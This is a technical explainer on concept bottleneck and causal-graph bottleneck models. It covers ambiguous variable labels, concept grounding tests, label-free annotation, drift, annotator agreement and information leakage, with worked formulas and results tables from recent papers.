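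A graph bottleneck that contained only the total would give a single answer anyway. It would learn one weight from its training data, where patients have high totals for a mixture of reasons. If LDL and HDL vary independently and LDL accounts for three quarters of the variance in the total, the best-fitting weight is

0.75 × 0.08 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.035

The model would then predict that raising the total by 20 adds 0.7 points to the risk, but the risk actually either rises by 1.6 points or falls by 2.0.

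This problem affects what-if questions but not corrections. If a nurse mistyped the total, entering the correct one still gives the right prediction for an average patient with that total.

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised a similar objection in 2008 to studies of whether obesity shortens life. People can reach the same body mass index through diet, exercise or surgery, and these may affect their lifespans differently. If a study compares people only by their body mass index, readers can't tell which of these changes its result applies to.

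The chest-clinic network also contains a combined variable, "tuberculosis or lung cancer". This label is precise enough there because the two diseases affect breathlessness only through whether the patient has at least one of them. The same label would be too broad if the target were survival after a course of antibiotics. Whether a label is precise enough therefore depends on the target as well as the wording.

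One fix is to split the variable into LDL and HDL, so that each what-if question about the formula above has one answer. But someone must then record both values for every training example, and there are more possible edges to check. Splitting one variable in a 20-variable graph raises the number of ordered pairs of variables from 380 to 420. The parts may also need splitting, until the remaining ways of changing each variable have about the same effect on the target.

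The designers also have to remove total cholesterol after they split it into LDL and HDL. Discovery algorithms commonly assume that the data contain no independences except those that follow from the graph (Spirtes, *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*). Keeping the total breaks this assumption because LDL and the total together determine HDL. Once both are known, HDL adds no information about heart disease, so an algorithm could wrongly delete the edge from HDL to heart disease.

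Another repair is to put the intervention into the label, as in "total cholesterol lowered by diet". This is clearer, but the model then needs records of who changed their diet. Longer labels also make a graph harder to read, and some automatic procedures exclude them. Oikarinen and colleagues used a 30-character filter for their label-free bottlenecks, which would exclude the cholesterol label because it has 33 characters. A third option is to keep the short label and report a range, here 5.4% to 9.0%, but calculating it requires knowing the effects of the parts.

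### When a synonym changes the graph

In *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) tested how slight changes to a label affect the causal graph a language model produces. They asked three language models about each possible edge in a graph with four variables: age, nutrition, health and mobility. Luminous drew fewer edges when they replaced "mobility" with "fitness", and Meta's OPT drew more when they replaced "age" with "aging".

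Some change may be justified. Willig and colleagues point out that fitness can include things mobility doesn't, such as physical conditioning. A runner with a broken leg may be fit but not mobile. It is harder to see why "aging" should have more causes or effects than "age". The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one small graph and from models released by 2022.

The wording of the question also affects the graph a model produces. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al.) used five versions, including "Are X and Y causally related?" and "Does X cause Y?" GPT-3's graph changed sharply between versions, while Luminous's and OPT's were more stable. GPT-4's graphs for the same four health variables needed 6.2 changes on average to match the reference graph, with a spread of 2.2. Part of this variation is legitimate, because three of the versions are only about whether two variables are related,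 while the other two are about direction.

Some labels also make sense only in their original setting. A well-known teaching network about earthquakes and burglar alarms includes the variables "John calls" and "Mary calls", where John and Mary are neighbours of the house with the alarm. GPT-4 reasonably replied that it knew nothing about these people and so couldn't tell whether an alarm would make them call. A definition such as "John, a neighbour, phones when he hears the alarm" would have supplied the missing context.

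Later tests on stronger models have mostly varied the prompt, added descriptions or removed the labels. They show that the proposed edges still depend on the text the model is given, but they don't isolate the effect of replacing one ordinary label with another, so the size of that effect remains uncertain for current models. Anyone building a graph can measure it with little effort by repeating the queries with alternative labels.

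### When the value does not follow the label

A label can also be precise and its edges correct while the network computes something other than what the label describes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) traces the evidence back to Margeloiu and colleagues, who tested concept bottleneck models in 2021 using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a value. The maps highlighted the background as well as the features the labels named. Raman and colleagues later covered the part of the image that a variable referred to, and the models still gave values for the hidden feature.

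In an example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) took a photograph of a hummingbird and masked the parts of the bird that several variables described. The scores for some of those variables went up, and two of the four variables shown became wrong, yet the model still identified the species correctly.

When a bird's wing is hidden, a model may infer its colour from the rest of the bird, as a birdwatcher would. The value labelled "green wing" then means something closer to "a species that usually has green wings". The two meanings agree for most birds but differ for a bird with unusual plumage, the case in which a person would most want to check the explanation.

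Masking is a rough test, however, because covering any part of an image can disturb a network. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, therefore compare the effect of removing the named part with the effect of removing another part of similar size from the same image:

selective drop = drop after removing the named part − drop after removing the other part

If the score for "red wing" falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when the wing is removed, but only to 1.9 when part of the tail is removed, the selective drop is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. If the score fell equally in both cases, the selective drop would be 0, which would suggest that the score doesn't depend specifically on the wing.

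Yan and colleagues also use this comparison to train a model. For each variable, the model scores every cell of a grid laid over the image and averages the scores to get the variable's value, so a reader can see which cells contributed to it. Training uses outlines of the relevant parts to raise the scores inside each part and lower them outside it. The researchers measured how well the strongest evidence for a variable lined up with the right part of the image. On this measure, their model beat the best of twelve earlier models by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points on six data sets, and its classification accuracy remained competitive.

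The training directly rewards part of the improvement in location. But the lead over the best earlier model was still 3.4 to 29.3 points when only 5% of the training images had outlines and recorded variables. The method suits variables that occupy a place in an image. It can't be applied directly to a variable like "smoker" in clinical notes, although someone could remove the sentence about smoking instead of an image region.

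### Values supplied by other models

Label-free methods avoid human annotation by taking the training values from another model, such as CLIP. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such values with expert annotations on three data sets. Every method had to use the experts' list of variables, so any disagreement came from the values, not the choice of labels.

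| Source of the values | Shapes: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes, and LLaVA is a language model that accepts images. Both matched the experts fairly well on birds but poorly on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The models surely learned the meaning of "red" in training, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images differ too much from the photographs in the models' training data. The team used small models to keep costs down, and larger or newer ones may do better.

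They then trained bottlenecks on the values. The next table compares one trained on expert annotations with one trained by the label-free method. The target scores are F1 scores. The variable scores measure how well each value separates cases with the named feature from cases without it, and a score of 1 means perfect separation.

| Data set | Expert values: target | Expert values: variables | Label-free: target | Label-free: variables |
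|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Faces | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Random guessing normally scores 0.5 on this measure, so values such as 0.25 are hard to take literally, but the gap between the two bottlenecks is still clear. On all three data sets, the label-free model's variables matched their labels much less closely, yet it predicted the target about as well as the other model or better, so checking only the target predictions would not have revealed the problem.

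A bottleneck with enough variables can predict well even if the variables don't match their labels. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied bottlenecks that convert a trained network's internal activity into named variables without changing the network. They replaced the learned variables with random combinations of that activity, which have no meaning. As they added more random variables, accuracy approached that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with meaningful labels did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

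Random combinations can work because they preserve information that the next step can unscramble. Suppose a network's activity consists of two numbers, x and y, and two random variables take the values

2x + y = 7

x − y = −1

Anyone who knows the two combinations can solve for x = 2 and y = 3, and the final step of a bottleneck can learn to do much the same. Real networks have hundreds of numbers or more, but these tend to vary together, so a modest number of random combinations may be enough to recover most of them.

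To test whether the labels kept their meaning, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images for which they knew the correct value of every variable. Each image shows one object, such as a red striped square, and the model has to assign it to one of 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture. They measured accuracy with two versions of the final step. The first was fitted to the model's own values, as usual. The second used the true rule, under which an object counts as a red striped square only if the values for "red", "striped" and "square" indicate that it has all three properties.

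| Source of the training values | Variables correct | Classes correct, fitted final step | Classes correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True values, images of abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True values, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

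The fitted step compensates for wrong values. If the value labelled "red" is high for blue objects, the step learns to treat "red" as a sign of blue. The true rule can't adapt, so accuracy falls when the values don't match their labels. With Grounding DINO, it fell to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from random guessing.

The 85% accuracy of Grounding DINO's variables is weak evidence that it detects them well. Each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most variables are absent from any image, and a detector that finds hardly anything is still right about most of them. Grounding DINO did struggle to detect these features. It had a precision of 0.97 on Debole and colleagues' bird images, so a good result on one kind of image does not guarantee a good result on another.

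The abstract patterns show a different way for a label to fail. The training values were all correct, and "striped" meant the same thing throughout. But a page of stripes looks different from a small striped square, and what the network learned from one didn't transfer well to the other. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If it makes errors at rate ε, the distance between the sets is

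d = 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. An error rate of 0.1 gives a distance of 1.6. Across the pairs of image sets tested, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual increase in errors. The test is practical because nobody has to annotate the variables in the new images.

Random mistakes in the training values did little harm. If 25% of the values for "striped" are flipped at random, the average is 0.75 for striped objects and 0.25 for plain ones, so a model can still separate them. Consistent mistakes are worse because more training images won't correct them. If an annotating model marks "boat" in every image that contains water, the label "boat" will mean water in the new model.

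Schmalwasser and colleagues look for consistent mistakes by measuring the correlation between the annotator's errors and the network's internal activity. Grounding DINO did best of the three annotating models on this measure, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). Yet the bottleneck trained on its values did by far the worst under the true rule. The correlation therefore needs to be read together with the size of the errors, and calculating either requires some true values.

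### Drift when training continues

A variable's value can match its label at first and stop matching it after the model is updated. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen et al., 2026) studies bottlenecks that learn new classes in phases without keeping images from earlier phases. In each phase, a language model proposes variables for the new classes, and the program adjusts the whole bottleneck layer. A variable learned for early classes can therefore change meaning as the model learns later ones.

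To measure whether the labels kept their meaning, they compared each variable's values on test images with CLIP's scores for every label in the list. If a variable labelled "striped fur" still means that, its values should resemble CLIP's scores for "striped fur" more than those for most other labels. The table shows how often the correct label was among the five closest of the 979 labels on a subset of ImageNet.

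| Number of later phases | Ordinary training | Training with a stabilising term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.3% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 41.6% | 74.9% |
| 20 | 23.6% | 57.7% |

The stabilising term works as follows. Before each update, the program saves the values that the existing variables have on the new images. Training then maximises

agreement with the annotating model + β × agreement with the saved values

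The first part trains the variables on the new images, and the second keeps the old variables close to what they were. With β at 0, nothing prevents the old variables from changing. Setting β to 1 worked well in most tests.

Accuracy barely reflected the drift. With 20 phases, average accuracy was 66.1% under ordinary training and 66.9% with the stabilising term, even though the share of matching labels was more than twice as high with the term. The drift was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the researchers started from a network already trained on a large image collection. With 20 phases, 68.8% of the labels matched under ordinary training and 71.8% with the stabilising term.

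These figures rely on CLIP to judge the labels, so they would not reveal mistakes that CLIP also makes. They also come from separate training runs with different numbers of phases rather than from one model followed over time. Still, in all three data sets tested, the more often the bottleneck was updated under ordinary training, the fewer labels matched.

The choice of annotating model can change what a label means, so two bottlenecks with identical lists of labels can contain noticeably different variables. When Javadi and colleagues replaced CLIP with a newer model, SigLIP, as the source of training values, the share of matching labels on CIFAR-100 with five phases rose from 73.6% to 87.7%.

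### Accepting a variable only if annotators agree

Social scientists have long faced a similar problem when they sort documents by qualities such as aggression. They usually write a definition, have several people apply it separately and check whether they agree. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) makes such agreement a condition for including a variable in a text classifier.

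One language model reads pairs of texts that are similar but have different outcomes, and proposes a variable that could explain the difference. It must also supply a rule for applying the variable. The rule may be a search pattern, for a variable such as "contains a final game score", or a set of reading instructions, for one such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative". A second language model applies the rule to the texts. A third, from a different developer, does the same without seeing the second one's answers. The program rejects the variable unless their agreement reaches 0.70 on Cohen's kappa:

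κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both answer yes for half of the texts and they agree on 90%, p_e is 0.50 and κ is 0.80. If both answer yes for only 10% of the texts, they would agree on 82% by chance, so the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.44 and the variable fails.

A κ of 0.70 also limits how often each annotator can be wrong. If both make errors at the same rate η, and their errors are independent, then

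η ≤ (1 − √κ) / 2

If the two models' errors are independent, a κ of 0.70 implies an error rate of at most about 8%. But language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate.

The program then keeps only the variables that improve predictions beyond what the variables already chosen achieve. This discourages variables that merely restate the target. For example, an earlier method gave "mention of athlete or sports team" as a reason for classifying an article as sports news. A reader learns very little from that variable, even though it predicts the answer almost perfectly.

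Wang and colleagues compared their method with the earlier Text Bottleneck Model, in which a single language model both proposes the variables and applies them. Across ten tasks, the new method averaged 70.8% accuracy and the Text Bottleneck Model averaged 70.7%. In two of the tasks, people applied the definitions themselves, and the two methods' definitions differed greatly in clarity, as the average κ values in the table show.

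| Task | Who applied the definitions | Agreement-tested variables | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Pairs of people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | Majority of people and a language model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | Pairs of people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | Majority of people and a language model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The low figures in the last column mean that a person who reads a label and applies it to a text will often get a different value from the one the model used. They therefore can't reliably check the model's explanation, even if the final prediction is correct.

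Some of the new method's advantage comes from its search patterns, which give the same answer whoever runs them. Variables that require reading and judgement are a harder test. For five of these in the science and technology task, the two language models had an average κ of 0.75, but people had only 0.39. The formula above puts the limit on people's error rate at about 19%, not 8%. Five variables are too few for a firm estimate, but the result suggests that a screen based only on language models can pass definitions that people find unclear.

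Clear variables may also leave out what is hardest to define. On sarcasm, the agreement-tested variables reached 57.5% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for the older method. The older method's variables included "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", which nearly restate the question, but the clearer replacements captured little of what makes a text sarcastic. The agreement-tested method also costs $5 to $15 and takes three to ten hours for 1,000 texts, while the older method costs $1 to $2.

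### A test protocol for labels

Agreement on a variable's value doesn't show that its label is precise enough for a what-if question. Two laboratories will agree almost perfectly on a patient's total cholesterol, but "set it to 200" is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify how the total is changed. For every variable that users may want to change, a specialist should therefore list the ways of changing it and assess whether they would affect the target differently.

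1. **Paraphrase the labels.** Ask a specialist for alternatives that mean the same thing in this setting, such as "current smoker" and "smokes at present". Have the language model propose the graph again with each version, and repeat the original version as a control. Then divide the number of edges two graphs share by the number that appear in either. If they share six edges, and six others appear in only one of them, the overlap is 0.5. If repeating the original label gives an overlap of 0.9, most of the difference comes from the wording.

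2. **Measure agreement.** Give at least two people the written definition and the same set of cases, with enough examples where the feature is present. Calculate κ between the people, and then between the people and the model's values. A low score for the people points to a poor definition. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the definition is clear and the fault lies in the computed value.

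3. **Alter the evidence.** Change "smokes 20 a day" in a patient's notes to "has never smoked" and check that the value for "smoker" falls. Then change an unrelated sentence of similar length, or the hospital's letterhead, and check that it stays the same. For images, remove the named part and a control part of similar size.

4. **Retest after every update.** Keep a fixed set of cases with values that people have checked, and compare the model's values with them one variable at a time. Do this after retraining and after any change to the model that supplies the training values. Include recent cases as well, because a variable that still works on old X-rays may fail on images from a new machine.

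## How information gets past the labels

The label "bronchitis" suggests a yes or a no, but most bottlenecks pass a number such as 0.83 to the step that predicts the target. That step can therefore respond to differences that mean nothing to a reader. When designers train it together with the step that produces the number, training adjusts the number in any way that improves the final prediction. Suppose age helps to predict breathlessness and the model has no variable for age. The network could give younger patients with bronchitis a value of 0.83 and older ones 0.87. Both values mean "yes", so the variable is as accurate as before, and a reader sees only that both groups have bronchitis.

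*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration of this leakage. It showed that when a model passes on probabilities or other continuous values, the final step can extract information from them about the target or other variables.

Leakage between variables makes corrections less effective. For example, the value for "bronchitis" may depend too heavily on whether the patient's notes mention cigarettes. If a doctor corrects "smoker" from yes to no, the value for "bronchitis" still partly reflects the mistaken evidence of smoking.

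A side channel carries information to the prediction without passing through the named variables. In a hybrid model, for example, the final step receives both the named variables and a set of unnamed numbers computed from the input.

Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2022, leave more room for leakage inside each variable. The network computes two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each variable, one for "present" and one for "absent". As Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, sets out, it then mixes them according to the probability p that the variable is present:

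e = p × e_present + (1 − p) × e_absent

Suppose a patient has a 0.83 chance of bronchitis, with a "present" vector of (4, 1) and an "absent" vector of (0, 2). Their probability-weighted mixture is (3.32, 1.17). The network computes both vectors from the input, so another patient with the same 0.83 chance and the same "absent" vector might have a "present" vector of (4, 7), which gives a mixture of (3.32, 6.15). If a doctor confirms that both patients have bronchitis, their vectors become (4, 1) and (4, 7). The final step can still produce different predictions for the two patients, although their named values are identical.

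### Measuring leakage

A predicted variable that contains only what its label describes shouldn't reveal more about the target than the true value does. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure based on this idea, which Parisini and colleagues had proposed a year earlier:

concept-task leakage = max(0, (I(predicted variable; Y) − I(true variable; Y)) / H(Y))

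I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target Y before anything else is known.

Take a yes-or-no target that is "yes" for half the patients, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. If a variable matches the target for a share q of the patients, and is wrong equally often in both directions, it carries

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits

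A true variable that matches the target 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits of information about the target. If the predicted variable matches the target 90% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits, and the leakage is 0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34 bits. The extra information must have come from somewhere other than the true variable. The predicted value here is either yes or no, so leakage can occur even without fractional values.

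The corresponding measure for two variables compares how much their predicted values share with how much their true values share:

inter-concept leakage = max(0, (I(predicted A; predicted B) − I(true A; true B)) / √(H(predicted A) × H(predicted B)))

In the chest clinic, smoking and bronchitis share only 0.07 bits of information, because many smokers don't have bronchitis and many non-smokers do. Suppose a model predicts that half the patients smoke and that half have bronchitis, and the two predictions agree for 81% of patients. The predictions then share 0.30 bits. The leakage is the extra 0.23 bits, which arises because the model's bronchitis predictions match its smoking predictions too closely.

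Both measures compare the amount of information but not its content. If a predicted variable loses 0.1 bits of legitimate information about the target and gains 0.1 bits from the hospital's letterhead, its score is 0. A score above 0 therefore suggests leakage more strongly than a score of 0 suggests there is none.

Moreau and colleagues measured leakage in a model that classifies news articles from their text and pictures. The variables the model predicted badly leaked significantly more about the target than the others did. Variables that leaked more about the target also tended to leak more about one another.

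A cruder test, which requires no estimate of information, is to shuffle each variable's recorded values among the training examples and retrain the model. The variable labeled "bronchitis" is then unrelated to whether a patient has bronchitis. If the predictions depended only on what the labels describe, they should now be no better than always guessing the most common answer. Any accuracy above that level comes from information that got through in another way. The test shows how much of this information a design can let through, but not how much the original model let through, since a model with useful variables may rely less on other information.

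### Why accurate variables are not enough

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to how these models are trained. Training encourages each internal value to encode its variable but doesn't penalise any other information it encodes. In the extreme case, one value could encode the whole image and still predict its variable perfectly.

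This also explains why a correction can make a prediction worse. The program typically records that a feature is present by overwriting the internal value with a standard high one, such as the 95th percentile of the values seen in training. This erases any other information in the old value, and the final step may have depended on that information.

Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each internal value z towards a fixed point, which is 3 if the true variable is "yes" and −3 if it is "no":

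penalty = γ × Σ_j (z_j − g_j)², where g_j is 3 or −3

They also add random noise to each value, which hides small differences. Together, the penalty and the noise let each value carry little information beyond the yes or no. The setting γ controls the penalty's strength.

One test of the method used computer-generated scenes, in which the model had to identify an object's shape. The named variables were the object's other properties, such as colour and size, which reveal very little about shape. Two models that pass on only yes-or-no values identified the shape 29.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four shapes. An ordinary bottleneck identified it 100% of the time, so almost all of its accuracy came from information that the labels don't describe.

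To test what else the models' internal values contained, small networks were trained to predict facts from them that weren't among the variables. The table shows how much the internal values reduced uncertainty about these facts, beyond what the true variables explained. In the last column, the models classify photographs using 64 attributes, and the facts to predict are the other attributes on the list.

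| Model | Scenes: floor and wall colour | Scenes: orientation | CIFAR-10 photographs: other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 42.7% | 19.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 20.6% | 18.5% |
| CEM | 15.8% | 40.9% | 27.2% |
| Bottleneck with weak penalty | 2.5% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
| Bottleneck with strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% |

The penalty removed the hidden facts from the generated scenes but had little effect on the photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing such facts completely is still difficult when images vary a lot.

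The weak penalty also left a large leak that the table doesn't measure. The model still identified the shape 100% of the time under this penalty, so its values must have contained the shape, even though they contained little about the colours. Only the stronger settings closed this leak, and accuracy then fell to about 30%.

### A low score from a model that bypassed its variables

For most real data, nobody knows the rule that connects the variables to the target. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore built a benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* from images of two types of fictional robots. They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from body features such as head shape, feet and antennae.

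Both leakage scores were calculated for four designs, using one training run of each. A probabilistic bottleneck represents each variable as a probability distribution over vectors. An energy-based bottleneck scores how well an image, a set of variable values and a target fit together.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
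| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model predicts the robot's type directly from the image until somebody corrects a value. Its variables contain almost no extra information because its prediction doesn't use them. This makes the model look the cleanest, but the scores only measure what the variables contain, so they can't detect a side channel.

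Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether predictions depend on more than the yes-or-no answers. They replaced each model's probabilities with the answers those probabilities implied. For example, if a model gave antennae a probability of 0.83, they entered "present". This should not affect a model that uses only the answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose values they replaced.

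| Variables and their training values | Model | Given its own answers | Given the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct variables, true values | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Correct variables, true values | CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Variables listed from a sample, values from CLIP | Label-free bottleneck | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Variables listed from a sample, values from CLIP | CEM | −3.6 | −1.0 |
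| Variables listed from a sample, values from CLIP | Energy-based bottleneck | −44.5 | −43.2 |

The ordinary bottleneck used only the answers, because its final step was trained on true yes-or-no values. The label-free bottleneck lost 11 points when given its own answers and about 15 when given the true ones, so most of the loss came from erasing the original numbers rather than from the content of the correction. The energy-based model did worst because any correction makes it switch from using the image to using its variables.

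The drops don't measure leakage exactly, because rounding 0.55 to "present" also discards legitimate uncertainty, and the label-free model's replacement values were near the extremes of its normal range.

The pattern also appeared on real photographs of 25 bird species, although in only one run. Correcting every variable raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered the accuracy of a label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5%.

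### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because lists of variables are almost always incomplete. A model restricted to the listed variables can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" isn't among them. Collecting more annotations is expensive, and designers can't foresee every variable a future task will need. Language models can propose longer lists, but the resulting bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. If accuracy matters, some information has to reach the prediction by another route.

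Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. If R is the part of the model's internal values that doesn't represent the named variables C, it should contain everything else in the input X that helps to predict the target Y:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Each variable's own information about the target should also stay in the part that a correction overwrites. A doctor could then change "bronchitis" without erasing the patient's age, and no copy of "bronchitis" would remain elsewhere to counteract the change.

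The proposed training method adds a term to the usual objective:

total loss = usual loss + λ × loss on the target when every variable has its true value

The extra term trains the model to predict well after a person has corrected every variable. Storing the true values again in R would not improve these predictions, because the corrected variables already provide them. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training will usually find the simpler solution, in which R holds only information the variables lack.

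The main test used bird photographs with only 22 named variables, but a hybrid model could also pass information through 500 unnamed numbers. With the extra term, the hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model whose final step had learned from true values alone. The two models predicted the named variables about equally well. Corrections improved this hybrid's predictions but barely helped such hybrids without the extra term.

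For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. The models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two differently initialised copies of the model without unnamed numbers shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with that model. This suggests that a well-trained leaky model uses the named variables in much the same way as a model with little leakage.

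Critics of leakage object that a reader can't reconstruct a prediction that depends on unlabelled information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when variables are missing, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This reply confuses explaining a prediction with explaining the outcome. The labelled variables in a model without leakage may not explain why a bird is a sparrow, but they account for why the model predicted "sparrow". In the hybrid, they account for only part of the prediction. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how large that part is, because hundreds of small contributions from unnamed numbers can together outweigh them.

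Some critics also worry about safety, since leaked information can include accidental patterns such as the hospital's letterhead. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern but sets it aside because every neural network can learn such shortcuts. That is true, but many people want a bottleneck so that they can spot these shortcuts, and they can't do that if the letterhead influences the prediction without appearing among the variables.

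Leaked information may also be unusable in unfamiliar cases. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CEM on robots with six types of feet and tested it on robots with four others. Its vectors contained the shape of the new feet, since a simple classifier fitted to the new robots could distinguish pointed from flat feet almost perfectly. But a classifier fitted to the training robots was right only 30% to 90% of the time on the new ones, depending on the run. The CEM's own accuracy also fell, from about 90% on familiar feet to between 71% and 83% on new ones.

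The defence is therefore convincing when users mainly want accurate predictions that they can improve with corrections. This applies to the CEM in the robot tests, where supplying true values substantially improved its predictions when the variables were sound. The defence is weak when users need the named variables to account for the whole prediction.

### What the graph constrains

Any variable in a graph bottleneck can leak information. In C2BM the edges can leak information too, because their weights depend on the whole input. De Felice and colleagues prove that C2BM is a universal approximator whatever its causal graph, which means that with large enough networks it can approximate essentially any relationship between the input and the target.

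A single equation shows how this can happen. Suppose bronchitis is the only parent of breathlessness, so that

breathlessness = σ(θ × bronchitis)

Suppose two patients both have a value of 0.9 for bronchitis. If the network gives the edge from bronchitis to breathlessness a weight of 3.27 for one patient and −3.27 for the other, their predicted chances of breathlessness are 95% and 5%. The network can therefore produce any probability from the same value and the same edge by changing the weight. It could also produce any probability if the graph had no edges, because C2BM predicts a variable without parents directly from that variable's embedding.

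This helps explain why C2BM was as accurate on the Insurance network with a partly wrong graph as with the reference graph. A theorem about what a model can do doesn't show what training will produce, but C2BM does seem to use this freedom. When De Felice and colleagues removed selected variables from the Alarm network, C2BM predicted blood pressure correctly 60.5% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary bottleneck and 62.8% for the opaque network.

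C2BM computes all its embeddings from the same input, so a letterhead in that input can affect the equations for both bronchitis and breathlessness. The graph has no edge for that connection. This weakens the defence that the embedding only acts as a structural equation's noise term, because in a standard causal graph without unmeasured common causes, the noise terms of different variables are independent.

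The graph still constrains what happens when a person changes a named variable. The input stays the same, so the weights do too, and the change can affect only downstream variables. As in the hiring example, holding the intermediate variables fixed blocks the change's effect on the target. But the graph doesn't constrain which parts of the input determine the weights, or whether an edge raises or lowers the prediction for a given patient.

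Corrections also remove the extra information unevenly. In the one-parent example, setting bronchitis to 1 leaves one patient with a 96% chance of breathlessness and the other with a 4% chance. Setting it to 0 gives both a 50% chance, because the weight no longer matters.

The leakage scores could miss all of this. The value for bronchitis might contain no leaked information while the weight encodes the letterhead, much as the energy-based model had variables without leakage but didn't use them. A more direct test is to give the model two patients' notes in turn, with every named variable except the target fixed at the same values. If the predictions differ, information is reaching the target without passing through the named variables.

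### Ways to reduce leakage

A designer can restrict each label's value to yes or no. This removes the decimals but also the model's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". Park keeps some of the uncertainty by sampling. If bronchitis has a probability of 0.83, about 83% of the samples have a "yes" for bronchitis, and the model averages the final predictions. The final step receives only yes-or-no values, so it can't treat 0.83 as a code for a patient's age. In Park's tests, a simpler model with yes-or-no values was 0.3 points less accurate on birds and 1.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than one that passed on probabilities.

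Park reports no leakage in the sampling model, but yes-or-no values don't rule out leakage in general. In the worked case above, the predicted variable was binary and still leaked 0.34. If training on the target can influence the variables, it can turn doubtful cases into "yes" whenever that helps the final prediction. The 112 bird variables may produce many such cases.

Training the two steps separately prevents the target from influencing the variables. In sequential training, the first step learns to predict the variables, and the second then learns from those predictions. The second step can still use any extra information in those predictions, such as clues to a bird's species in the value for "green wing".

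Independent training teaches the second step from the true label values, so that step never learns to use extra information in the predicted values. When the model is used, however, that step receives predicted values, which contain errors it didn't see in training. In the bird tests in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), independent training lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 63.9% for models that pass on probabilities.

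Penalties let designers keep training both steps together. Moreau and colleagues add the square of the estimated difference in information to the training objective:

penalty = ((I(predicted variable; Y) − I(true variable; Y)) / H(Y))²

In the worked case, the penalty is 0.34² = 0.12. Squaring also penalises a predicted variable that contains too little information about the target. But the penalty, like the measure, can't detect when other information replaces legitimate information without changing the total.

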